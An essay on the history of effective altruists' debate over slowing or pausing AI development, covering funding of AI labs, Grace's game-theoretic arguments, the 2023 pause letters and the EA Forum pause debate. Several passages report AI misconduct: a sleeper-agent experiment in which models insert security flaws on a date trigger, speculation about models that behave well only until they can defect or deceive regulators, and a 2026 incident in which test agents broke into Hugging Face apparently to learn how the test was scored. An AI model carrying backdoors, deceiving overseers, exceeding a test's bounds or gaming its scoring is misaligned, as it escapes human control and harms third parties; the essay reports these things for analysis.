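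People in or near the movement led Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Tallinn led the first, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the EA-linked Center for Emerging Risk Research, and people outside the movement such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, a self-described effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

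Moskovitz later told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He said this on the day Anthropic went public in November 2026, while urging it to slow down, so it is weaker evidence of his motives than a statement from 2021 would have been.

### The long reflection

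While donors were backing AI companies, two of the movement's founders argued that humanity should take its time over its largest decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and a one in ten chance of one caused by unaligned AI, which was higher than for all other causes combined.

Ord wanted humanity to first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It could then begin a "long reflection", in which people would work out what kind of future was best before committing to anything irreversible. This might take centuries or longer, and ordinary life would go on in the meantime. Safety has to come first because if the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years.

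Ord thought a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe in itself, because humanity would never fulfil its potential.

William MacAskill suggested that the long reflection might last as long as a million years. His main worry, set out in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), was "lock-in". Whoever controlled the first AGI might be able to fix their own values indefinitely, including their moral mistakes. He doubted that a full long reflection would ever happen and treated it as an ideal to approximate. He also saw a paradox, since people would have to lock in some rules to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

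The idea can support opposite policies on AI. If humanity can become safe without superintelligence, it should reflect first and then decide whether to build it. But if only an aligned superintelligence could end the danger from engineered pandemics and other weapons, humanity would have to build one before the reflection could begin, and so make its most consequential decision without the reflection meant to guide it.

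### Why not slow down?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studied the future of AI at the EA-funded research group AI Impacts, collected the usual reasons against a slowdown. She wrote after this period ended, so her list may include newer arguments, but some of the arguments on it were already in Karnofsky's 2016 essay.

The most common reason was that it looked politically impossible. Persuading AI professors of the danger seemed hard enough, let alone the public or several governments. It looked that way because few people outside the field thought about AI risk, which changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked only for research in 2015, has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence. This shows that a public campaign is possible, though not that it would lead to a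 treaty.

People also expected that if some developers stopped building advanced AI, their rivals would carry on. They thought a campaign by the AI safety community would mostly affect American companies, especially the careful ones that listened to it, so reckless developers would get ahead. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a verifiable joint halt. More companies compete now than in 2017, which makes agreement harder, but their dependence on large data centres makes cheating easier to detect.

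A more technical argument concerned unused computing power, or "overhang". If governments banned large training runs for ten years while better chips halved the price of computation every two and a half years, the same budget would buy sixteen times as much computation when the ban ended. Developers could then make in one jump the progress that would otherwise have come in steps, which would have left time to notice problems. In the 2010s the possible jump was especially large, because even the biggest training runs cost a tiny fraction of what a large technology company could afford. Leading developers now spend heavily on data centres built for AI, so less of the hardware suited to training stands idle. The argument still applies to any pause during which chips keep improving.

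Some people drew a different conclusion from the idea that safety work is most useful on systems close to the dangerous ones. They wanted to get as near to dangerous AI as possible and then stop to do the safety work. The plan requires someone to recognise when to stop and every competitor to stop at the same point.

Finally, many feared losing AI researchers' goodwill. Karnofsky had warned that researchers who opposed regulation might become hostile to any discussion of risk, and Grace found that people saw pushing for a slowdown as betraying friends at AI companies. In 2015 the field was small and most of its leading researchers stayed out of the debate about catastrophe, but that also changed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who signed the 2015 letter, both later signed the call for prohibition.

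Perhaps the technology changed the most. Karnofsky opposed regulation in 2016 partly because existing systems posed few risks. At the time, the most impressive ones played Go. He objected to regulating too early, but left open the possibility of regulating later.

Grace also suspected that some people had motives they were less willing to defend, such as the hope that AI would cure ageing in time to save them. Bostrom had recognised this in 2003 as a possible reason for haste.

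Dissent was rare and usually stopped short of asking for a halt. Hoffman wanted donors to avoid making the race worse. Grace found this view popular even among people who dismissed active efforts to slow AI. One of Hoffman's commenters replied that hope did not lie in "trying to sneak the AGI cat back in the bag". Even in 2023, the compiler of a *Slowing AI reading list* found little research on whether or how to slow AI down. But Grace had spent many months arguing about the question in person, and had noticed people moving towards her view.

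## 2022 to mid-2023: slowing down becomes a respectable proposal

In the first half of 2022, Yudkowsky saw no hope in asking AI companies to stop. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He expected five other developers to be able to build a lethal system two years after the leading one could, and he thought only a halt to progress in both chips and software "across the whole Earth" would change this. In March 2023 he called for roughly such a halt in *TIME* magazine. By then, two essays had opened slowing down to debate among people in and around effective altruism, and ChatGPT had extended the debate to the general public.

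### Friends on both sides

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, has many readers among effective altruists and rationalists, and he has often defended the movement there. In August 2022 he published *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, also released as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22*. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists thought of themselves as one "fossil fuel community", went to the same parties and sometimes swapped jobs. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, with two of the biggest safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more powerful.

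People at those companies could reply that building AI and aligning it go together, much as aircraft makers also work to prevent crashes. But many safety researchers believed that nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligence and that the best hope was to delay it. For them, the friendship was harder to explain. They could have copied the environmentalists by being cooler towards friends who took jobs advancing AI and lobbying for regulation. Even clumsy rules might work, since European restrictions on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had more or less stopped those industries.

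Alexander then explained why they had not. His reasons included the familiar fears of losing a race and losing researchers' goodwill. He also thought a shaming campaign would mostly hurt "the companies most capable of feeling shame", according to passages collected in Scene Wiki's *Anthropic*. In 2022 those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that informed people disagreed over whether Anthropic had already begun building what it was founded to guard against, but that this was "probably only a matter of time".

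The friendship had drawbacks that are easier to see in hindsight. *What just happened?*, a later retrospective, argues that an "extreme fear" of criticising in public let the line between alignment work and ordinary AI development erode. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that for years worked privately with researchers, executives and policymakers and deliberately left the public out.

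Readers took Alexander's essay as a case against slowing down, and some cited him as an authority for that view. He objected twice, in notes preserved in Scene Wiki's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. He had meant to survey opinions, and in March 2023 he wrote of slowing AI, "I'm not against it". By then he had also grown more critical of the companies' strategy. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind and others had quickly caught up with OpenAI, so in his view nobody had gained a commanding lead and everyone had lost time.

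### Grace's case for trying

Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022. She thought her colleagues applied a double standard. They had spent a decade and a half on the wildly ambitious plan of designing a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they thought it naive to try to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She claimed only that some effort to slow AI was probably a good idea, and that nobody had thought about it enough to rule it out.

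By "slowing down" she meant less AI progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier projects to safer ones, or a halt to particular kinds of work until people could be confident they were safe. Such a halt might be permanent if a system turned out to be inherently unsafe.

She first argued that technology can be held back. Societies have slowed nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. She wrote that American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic editing of babies, and this restraint did not require a treaty. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. Commercial pressure can also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious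 attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

The examples show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Few of these technologies promised one country a decisive advantage over another. Nuclear weapons did, and nine countries now have them. The vaccine example can also be used to argue against restraint, because decades of caution may have led to many deaths.

Grace thought people dismissed the idea partly because they pictured sabotage or a world government. She listed more ordinary methods. Researchers who think their work could kill everyone can collectively refuse to do it. Funders can move money from building larger models to understanding existing ones. Governments or manufacturers can restrict the supply of chips. Companies can agree in advance on precautions for specified situations, as geneticists did at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Journals can record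 who made a discovery but withhold the details, as the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged to keep nuclear research from helping Nazi Germany.

AI development could also slow down without everyone signing an agreement. People all over the world avoid eating sand because it does them no good, and avoid Victorian dress because others would find it odd. If advanced AI would probably kill its makers, good information alone might deter most of them. Countries might also pass similar laws without coordinating, since no government wants to lose power to machines.

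The safety researcher Steven Byrnes had predicted that a push for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Grace answered that the typical machine-learning researcher in her surveys gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of causing human extinction, and that many researchers therefore had reason to welcome caution. She also disputed that asking people to stop endangering others was a betrayal.

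She answered the worry that ignorant regulators would write bad rules by arguing that it takes much less understanding to slow an industry down than to make it run well. She also argued that a delay of even a year or two was worthwhile, because some of the world's eight billion people might use the time to find a solution, or might change their minds about AI as quickly as they did about Covid in February 2020.

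### When a race is not a race

The fear that someone less careful would win was the hardest to answer, and Grace approached it with simple games. In one, two developers, Alice and Bob, each decide whether to build AI. A developer who builds loses one unit, but one who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth ten units. If AI is safe, each does better by building regardless of what the other does, so the result is an arms race.

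Grace then added a 50% chance that if anyone builds, both lose everything. If Alice builds alone, she gives up one unit and is equally likely to gain ten or lose ten, so on average she loses one. If both build, each gives up one and has a 50% chance of losing ten. If only Bob builds, Alice loses ten whether Bob wins or the catastrophe happens.

| Alice's expected result | Bob holds back | Bob builds |
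|---|---|---|
| Alice holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Alice builds | −1 | −6 |

Alice should now do whatever Bob does. If each can assure the other that they will hold back, neither has a reason to start.

That result depends on the 50%. Let p be the chance of catastrophe. If Bob holds back, building gives Alice

10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p

which is positive whenever p is below 45%. If Bob builds, joining him gives her −1 − 10p instead of −10, which is better whenever p is below 90%. So at the 5 to 10% that researchers typically gave, Grace's game is an ordinary arms race after all.

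But in the game, extinction is also no worse than defeat, since each is a loss of 10. If extinction is a loss of 100, Alice's expected payoff from building alone is 9 − 110p, and she should not start unless the risk is below about 8%. She should still join Bob if he had started, because in the game two builders are no more dangerous than one. But if one builder brings a 10% risk and two bring 20%, Alice's expected loss is 1 + 20 = 21 if she joins and 9 + 10 = 19 if she stays out, so she should hold back even while Bob races. People who accept the same estimate of risk can therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how bad it would be to lose, or on how much one more competitor adds to the danger.

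Grace also built a fuller model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, an unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Bob puts all his effort into speed, and he would spoil even a good outcome 5% of the time. Alice has an even chance of winning if she ignores safety and no chance if she works only on safety. Half of her safety work benefits Bob.

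In Grace's model, Alice should work only on safety, despite this apparent reason to race. A simplified calculation shows why. It counts only the best outcome, and assumes that an unaligned AGI leads to it in the remaining 86% of cases, or 82% if Bob controls the AGI. If both race, the chance of the best outcome is about 84%. If Alice works on safety, Bob wins, but her work moves him halfway from 82% to the 95% he would reach with a fully safe system, so the chance is about 88%. Alice should race instead if Bob would use less than about a sixth of her safety work. A rival company that reads the same papers might well use more than that, but a secret military project might not.

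### Replies

One of the best replies in the discussion of *We can prevent progress* was that slowing AI is valuable only if safety research does not slow down with it. If both run at half speed, developers reach each level of capability later, but with the same amount of safety work done. This slightly overstates the point, because governments and the public would still gain time. But the reply is a serious problem for Grace's argument that ignorant regulators are good enough, since rules that obstruct everything also obstruct safety research.

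On the older argument for moving fast now and stopping just short of dangerous AI, Grace thought the considerations could go either way.

Another complaint was that trying to slow AI had begun to damage alignment research. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argued that almost any work can be described as speeding AI up, and that researchers had become afraid even to publish on alignment. The essay did not reject every slowdown, and its complaint applies much less to a law that binds all developers than to researchers who hold back their own work.

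Opinion in the movement has since moved towards Grace's view. A later EA Forum essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the basic case for restraint "obvious", because safety work takes time.

### The letters of 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay appeared, and it had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release. In December 2022, 38% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and by August 2023 the share had risen to 52%. The increase cannot be attributed to ChatGPT alone, because the public warnings of spring 2023 came between the two surveys.

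On the EA Forum, a commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI’s latest post* wrote that the companies leading the feared race had all been founded with safety in mind, and concluded that the AI safety community had created the race. Another commenter thought effective altruists might have to give up their close ties to the industry. In March, *The case for slowing down AI* introduced general readers to Grace's phrase about not building "the doom machine" and called the idea "practically taboo" in the tech industry.

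On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the developers did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose it. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would oversee. Work on other kinds of AI could continue.

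More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Tallinn and Musk, who had registered a new AI company earlier that month. Six months was far too short to solve alignment, but a pause could have shown whether competitors were able to stop together, which they did not try to do.

The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. LeCun rejected the letter's premise. Hinton, who left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers, also declined to sign. He told CNN that the Chinese would not stop even if Americans did.

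Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that under present conditions he expected a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth. He called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. He also wanted them to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this last point as a call to violence, and he explained that he meant states enforcing a treaty. The plan follows from what he had written in 2022, because if weaker developers would soon catch up with any leader who stopped, only a halt that covers all of them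 is worth having.

Within a few months, there were several proposals for slowing down. *Navigating AI Risks (NAIR) #1* lists a six-month pause, a shutdown, and a slowdown lasting as long as AI systems kept failing on safety and posed high risks to society.

None of the movement's main organisations adopted the demand for a pause. Karnofsky had begun a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy that March to work on safety standards for AI companies, which would set out when they should stop without requiring them to stop now. Open Philanthropy did have a part in the third public appeal of that spring, as a major funder of the nonprofit that organised it, the Center for AI Safety. On 30 May the center published a one-sentence statement that ranked human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a danger the whole world should work to reduce.

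This time Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei all signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and Tallinn. The sentence didn't call for any specific action, so people who wanted a worldwide ban and people racing to build AGI first could both sign it. It made worrying about the danger respectable, which advocates of a slowdown needed, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei went on building. That September the EA Forum held a formal debate on whether they should be made to pause.

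## September 2023: the EA Forum debates a pause

On 8 September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism announced a debate on the EA Forum about whether to push for a pause in AI development. According to *AI Pause Debate Week*, the page that collects the main posts, the March letter had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk, but many questions remained open. West invited eleven people, who wrote as individuals. Most either worked at organisations that EA donors fund or were EA-adjacent. Two of them, a professor and a researcher at a major AI company, stayed anonymous. Three posts opened the debate on 16 September, and the others followed at about one a day.

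West asked whether a pause would be good and whether campaigning for one would be. Because he chose the speakers, the debate is a better guide to the community's arguments than to how many people accepted each one. *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, the EA Forum's index of the posts, shows 263 points for the post in favour of public campaigning and 141 for the main post against a pause. These scores are only weak evidence of agreement, because readers also vote for posts that they find useful but disagree with.

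### Five kinds of pause

West had asked Scott Alexander to sum up, and Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) sorted the positions into five.

| Kind | What would happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | AI companies stop training more powerful models for a fixed time, such as six months. | They may need that long to prepare the next model anyway, and afterwards they carry on as before. |
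| Surgical pause | The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasts. | They may not know when they have reached that point or how big their lead is. |
| Regulatory pause | Governments hold back the most powerful models until a regulator can review them. | A model might deceive the regulator, or do harm during the tests. |
| Total stop | Governments forbid more powerful models altogether, perhaps for decades. | Chips and training methods keep improving, and some countries may refuse to join. |
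| No pause | Development goes on. | If alignment is harder than it looks, researchers may run out of time. |

Alexander wrote that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter that asked for one. He was not quite right, because Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, called a voluntary and temporary halt "an obviously good idea" in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023). Bensinger still thought such a halt fell far short of what was needed.

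Some of Alexander's other classifications were also imprecise. He listed Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy under the regulatory pause, but Larsen wrote that he was not advocating a pause yet. Holly Elmore, who had moved from animal advocacy to campaigning for a pause, told Alexander that he had taken the distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one from her opponents. She said most people who marched for a pause wanted a long one, which might end when alignment research succeeded or good regulation was in place. If alignment proved impossible, she said, the pause would at least keep people alive.

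The categories also overlap. One policy could be both "surgical", which describes when a pause starts, and "regulatory", which describes what has to happen before it ends. A later Forum post, *Deconfusing pauses*, instead divided proposals by purpose. It distinguished a moratorium, which is meant to prevent AGI for a long time and needs unprecedented international cooperation, from slowing, which is meant to gain time and can begin without everyone's consent.

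### What governments would have to do

In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim, of the research nonprofit ALTER, described what a pause would contain. He thought nobody could monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it. If only one company or country stopped, others would have little reason to believe it had stopped, and the least responsible developers would gain. He also thought any fixed rule would soon be out of date. He therefore wanted an international agreement, run by a body that could change the rules as the technology changed.

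An agreement like that takes years, so he wanted governments to start preparing immediately. Developers would register models larger than GPT-3, describe their training data and safeguards, and state in advance the capabilities they expected each model to have. Every country would also pass a law that, from 2025, banned training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed and approved it. People could keep using existing models and doing research on them. Bans on particular kinds of dangerous models would have no end date, but the regulator could relax them once safety experts agreed that systems of that kind were safe enough.

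Participants broadly agreed that governments would enforce such a ban by tracking high-performance chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that did not join. One reply under Manheim's post pointed out that Russia, Iran and North Korea made no such chips of their own. Alexander expected China's own chips to become good enough eventually, which would make the ban harder to enforce there.

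Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, which builds open AI models, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a realistic pause would cover only some Western countries, because any government that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, stood to gain enormous wealth and military power. Belrose expected illegal developers in the pausing countries to rent computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers to take jobs, perhaps remote ones, with companies in countries that had not paused. Legal developers would look for loopholes, for example by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. Countries that had paused might be tempted to attack those that had not.

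Manheim called this a straw man in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. He had proposed national measures as a step towards an international regime, and Belrose had seen his draft a week earlier. She replied that calling a pause a stop-gap would not bring about a treaty, and that he had to say whether the pause would still be worth having without one. Opponents and supporters kept talking past each other in this way. In a later dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander has an exasperated supporter insist, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!"

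Gerald Monroe, a commenter, offered to bet up to $1,000 that in the past 150 years nobody had effectively banned a technology that was powerful, profitable or militarily useful in the short term. As counterexamples, Manheim named human cloning, which Grace had also cited, and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, for which industry found substitutes. He also argued that treaties had limited the spread of nuclear weapons. But those treaties mostly stopped new countries from getting the bomb, while a pause in AI would require those already in the lead to stop. Manheim later said Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium was harder to get than he had argued, though not close to impossible.

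His deadline has passed. No international body had the power to reject an AI model in 2025, and none does now. But Alexander had argued that the difficulty of reaching an agreement is a poor reason not to start negotiating, since a country can talk for years and sign only if enough others do.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

Belrose opposed a pause even if it could be made to work. Her first reason was that engineers make complex systems safe by trying them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on a model that, in her view, people could already align "pretty well". As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They produced theories instead, most of which she considered useless or misleading.

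She was optimistic partly because people can inspect and change everything inside a neural network, which they cannot do with a brain. Training adjusts the strength of each connection in whichever direction improves the network's score. She argued that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, the plan would not improve its score, and training would almost surely weaken it.

Several readers disputed this. In the discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one pointed out that many tasks reward planning and gathering knowledge, and that a very capable planner might work out that power is useful. An honest model and one that behaved well only until it had a chance to do otherwise could earn the same score during training. Belrose's argument required the honest model to be simpler, so that training would tend to find it first, and her critics saw no reason to count on that. Others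 thought that a model trained to be polite had only learned to play a nicer character. One commenter added that MIRI's failure to solve alignment was weak evidence that the problem was easy, because most attempts would fail if MIRI was right about the difficulty.

One participant in the discussion suggested training a model to betray people in a game-like world, then seeing how much further training it would take to remove the habit. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a similar experiment. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The result shows that training can leave such a fault in place, which Belrose thought very unlikely. It does not show that ordinary training creates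 such faults, because the researchers introduced this one deliberately.

The experiment also didn't need a model stronger than GPT-4. That fits what Alexander heard in 2023, when the handful of alignment researchers he asked said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

Stronger models have since revealed problems that GPT-4 was too weak to cause. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), researchers sounded optimistic about alignment until the incident became public, and much less so afterwards. The episode supports Belrose's claim that researchers learn from capable systems, but undermines her claim that alignment was keeping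 up with those systems.

Stronger models can also do some of the safety research themselves, and a lasting pause at GPT-4 would have prevented this. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours a large effort to hold AI back, but still considers it extremely worthwhile to learn how to make automated alignment researchers safe.

### The jump at the end

Belrose's second reason was that ending a pause could cause a sudden jump in capability. She thought almost all the danger from misaligned AI came from such jumps, because they leave little time to notice and fix faults. When progress is gradual, each system is only slightly stronger than the last, and developers can use tested models to help align the next one. She expected progress to be gradual unless a pause interrupted it.

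Most proposals would have stopped large training runs but not the design of better chips, building up the overhang that opponents of a slowdown already feared. Belrose assumed that chips' performance per dollar would double every two and a half years, a sixteenfold gain in ten years. She added that existing models would get stronger during the pause, because cheaper computation would let them try many answers and check them.

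Better training methods could add far more to this overhang. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision halved every nine months. If chips and methods both keep improving at these rates, the cost of a given capability falls over t years by a factor of

2^(t/2.5 + t/0.75)

After ten years the factor is about 165,000, compared with 16 from chips alone. The nine-month figure is very uncertain and comes from one branch of AI. Researchers would also make fewer discoveries if they could not test their ideas in large models. Even so, the size of the jump depends mostly on whether research on methods continues, and that research is the hardest part of a pause to police.

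Elmore acknowledged that the problem might conceivably make a pause too dangerous. She proposed raising the limit on training in small scheduled steps, so that developers would use up the overhang gradually. Belrose doubted that politicians would keep to such a schedule. She expected the end of a pause to become a culture-war issue, and thought governments would hurriedly lift a pause if countries outside it began to catch up. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts made a similar point about the United States and China in an email to Alexander.

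Manheim agreed with Belrose about short pauses. He thought a company that knew it could resume in six months would spend the time building data centres and collecting data. In his exchange with Bensinger, he supposed that people would have a 50% chance of keeping control of AI if progress continued steadily for three years. A two-year pause followed by eighteen months of faster progress might lower that chance to 10%, even though it would delay the dangerous moment by six months.

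Bensinger replied that nobody would solve alignment in three years whether progress was smooth or not. He thought humanity's realistic hope was a global halt lasting decades, and that six more months would give governments more time to impose one.

A simple formula shows why they disagreed. Let s be the chance of surviving with steady progress and s′ the chance with a pause followed by a jump. Let g be the chance that governments use the extra time to impose a lasting halt, and assume that such a halt saves everyone. The pause is better if

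s′ + g(1 − s′) > s

With Manheim's 50% and 10%, g has to exceed 44%. Manheim also described someone who was 99.95% sure of doom without a pause. If a pause and a jump raised that to 99.99%, the pause would still be worthwhile if g exceeded 0.04%. Someone that pessimistic should welcome almost any delay, which is roughly how Bensinger reasoned.

He also dismissed the worry that a pause would help the least responsible developers. He did not think anyone could control a superintelligence, so he saw no advantage in a careful company building one first. The anonymous company researcher strongly disagreed that control was impossible. If a careful company could control a superintelligence, the worry about a pause would still apply.

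### Now or at the last moment

If a pause can last only a limited time, its timing matters. In *How to think about slowing AI* (2023), Stein-Perlman valued extra time before critical systems arrived, especially time when developers were already close to them. In Alexander's stylised example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West can stop for just under two years and still finish first. By the same reasoning, a three-month lead allows a pause of less than three months.

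The anonymous researcher proposed that developers pause when tests showed a model was dangerous. Evaluators would check, for example, whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. If it managed 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop until it could show that it had dealt with the danger. Safety researchers would then have stronger models to work with when the pause began. More people would support the rule because it would forbid only what had been visibly dangerous in tests, and nobody would have to give up existing work. AI companies were turning the same idea into responsible scaling policies that autumn.

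Forum commenters added that society might get only one chance to pause. If a government used up its political support on an early pause and nothing terrible happened, it might be unable to get another. If AI one day makes research ten times faster, a one-year pause then would hold back as much progress as a ten-year pause before the speedup.

Elmore thought this plan required too much precision. A pause that began at the last safe point would be fragile, because the first violation could produce a superintelligence. Winning public support and passing laws would also take an unknown amount of time, so anyone who wanted a pause later had to start asking now. A reader of West's announcement compared waiting for test results to walking towards an abyss in thick mist. Another reader replied that each round of testing thins the mist and produces evidence that could persuade sceptics.

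The two sides were closer in practice than they sounded. Manheim told the anonymous researcher that he could accept a pause triggered by tests if governments began work immediately, because climate and arms treaties take years to negotiate. Their remaining disagreement was over what to ask the public for.

### A pause that never ends

Barnett, who later argued for building AI quickly, worried that a pause might last too long. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Governments might ban it outright, keep extending a temporary pause, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build it. Germany, for example, suspended nuclear power in 2011 for what was meant to be three months, then phased it out. Barnett thought that if developers had to prove a system was not hiding its intentions, they might fail for decades or even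 centuries.

He argued that a long pause would eventually require a global police state. By one estimate of the brain's computing power, training a human-level AI might one day take only 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. If the price halves every two and a half years, the same computation will cost about $1,000 in 2048. Governments would then have to watch almost anyone with a computer and stop researchers from publishing better methods. Meanwhile, people would go without the wealth and cures that AI might bring.

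Barnett also rejected using Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument to justify such a delay. He argued that this assumes a civilisation that waits a million years will build a future as valuable as ours would. But if human values are so fragile that a small error in an AI would ruin them, a million years of cultural change might ruin them too.

Stein-Perlman replied that countries would probably abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. The anonymous researcher suggested banning research on AI and on better chips, and thought this would be much easier than policing everyone who owned a computer. Alexander found fears of world dictatorship silly but took the danger of an accidental permanent ban more seriously. He wrote that California had almost banned housebuilding without a police state. Barnett answered that a housing ban can have exceptions, while a ban on AI fails if even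 one country, such as Switzerland, permits it.

Belrose estimated that a global pause, if it worked, would have a roughly 30 to 40% chance of leading to tyranny, compared with a 1 to 2% risk of existential catastrophe from a failure of alignment. If tyranny is about as bad as extinction, the pause would be at least 15 times as dangerous as the risk it was meant to prevent. Someone who put the risk from AI at 50% and thought a pause would remove it could accept her estimate of tyranny and still want the pause.

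Manheim concluded from exchanges like this that people disagreed almost entirely about predictions rather than values. He found that hopeful, because evidence can settle predictions. The anonymous researcher was less sure that optimism about alignment should matter at all. In this researcher's view, the case for a pause depended on how much it would improve the odds, and it might help no more when the odds were bad than when they were good.

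Alexander thought a world that never built AI would face serious dangers, above all engineered diseases. He gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, and gave civilisation without AI at least a 50% chance of dying or declining steeply within a century. If that 50% is spread evenly, the risk over ten years of waiting is about 7%. A ten-year pause would then be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI from 20% to about 14% or less. Alexander expected the other dangers to take generations to build up, so the risk during an early pause would be lower than 7%. One reader checked the links he gave for his 50% figure and found that they fell far short of supporting it. Alexander was willing to consider either a surgical or a regulatory pause, but wanted a strong one only if other countries joined.

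### Taking the case to the public

Elmore wanted effective altruists to campaign openly for a global, indefinite pause on the most capable models until it was safe to continue. She thought that working inside AI companies made the movement too friendly to them and confused people, who did not expect anyone to help build a technology they considered deadly. She wrote that in animal welfare, protests outside a company make it more willing to negotiate with the moderates inside.

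She believed voters already agreed with her. In a poll in late August 2023, 58% of Americans supported a six-month pause. Earlier polls had found support between 51% and 61%, depending on the pollster and the wording. She thought "Pause AI" was short and hard to misunderstand, and that it put the burden on companies to show their products were safe. Like Grace, she thought even clumsy laws could help. American agencies took 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment, and if AI was five years from catastrophe, a delay of a few years would be very valuable. Some readers cared more about making the demand than about the policy itself, because they thought people who warned of extinction without asking anyone to stop would be hard to take seriously.

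The anonymous researcher expected a successful campaign to do harm. Companies under public pressure would favor safety work that looked good over the best alignment research, which is technical and hard to explain. If the public turned against a particular training method, companies might replace it with a more dangerous one. The researcher also feared that controversy would deadlock governments. The following month, Clare (2023) objected to the slogan in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*. He observed that people who block new houses ask for affordable homes and protected wildlife, which are hard to oppose, rather than saying they are against houses.

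Elmore's main fear was that AI would become a partisan issue. She imagined Donald Trump demanding a pause and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. The best protection she could suggest was a broad coalition.

Elmore held her first protest that month, outside Meta's office in San Francisco. By 2026 she was leading the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, and Transformer reported that she had spoken at a protest called Stop the AI Race. In September 2026, according to the EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The demand for a pause had reached Congress within three years, which few participants in the 2023 debate had thought likely enough to discuss. Both sponsors come from the left, so the bill is not yet evidence of the broad coalition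 Elmore wanted.

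## Conditional positions: commitments to stop if danger appears

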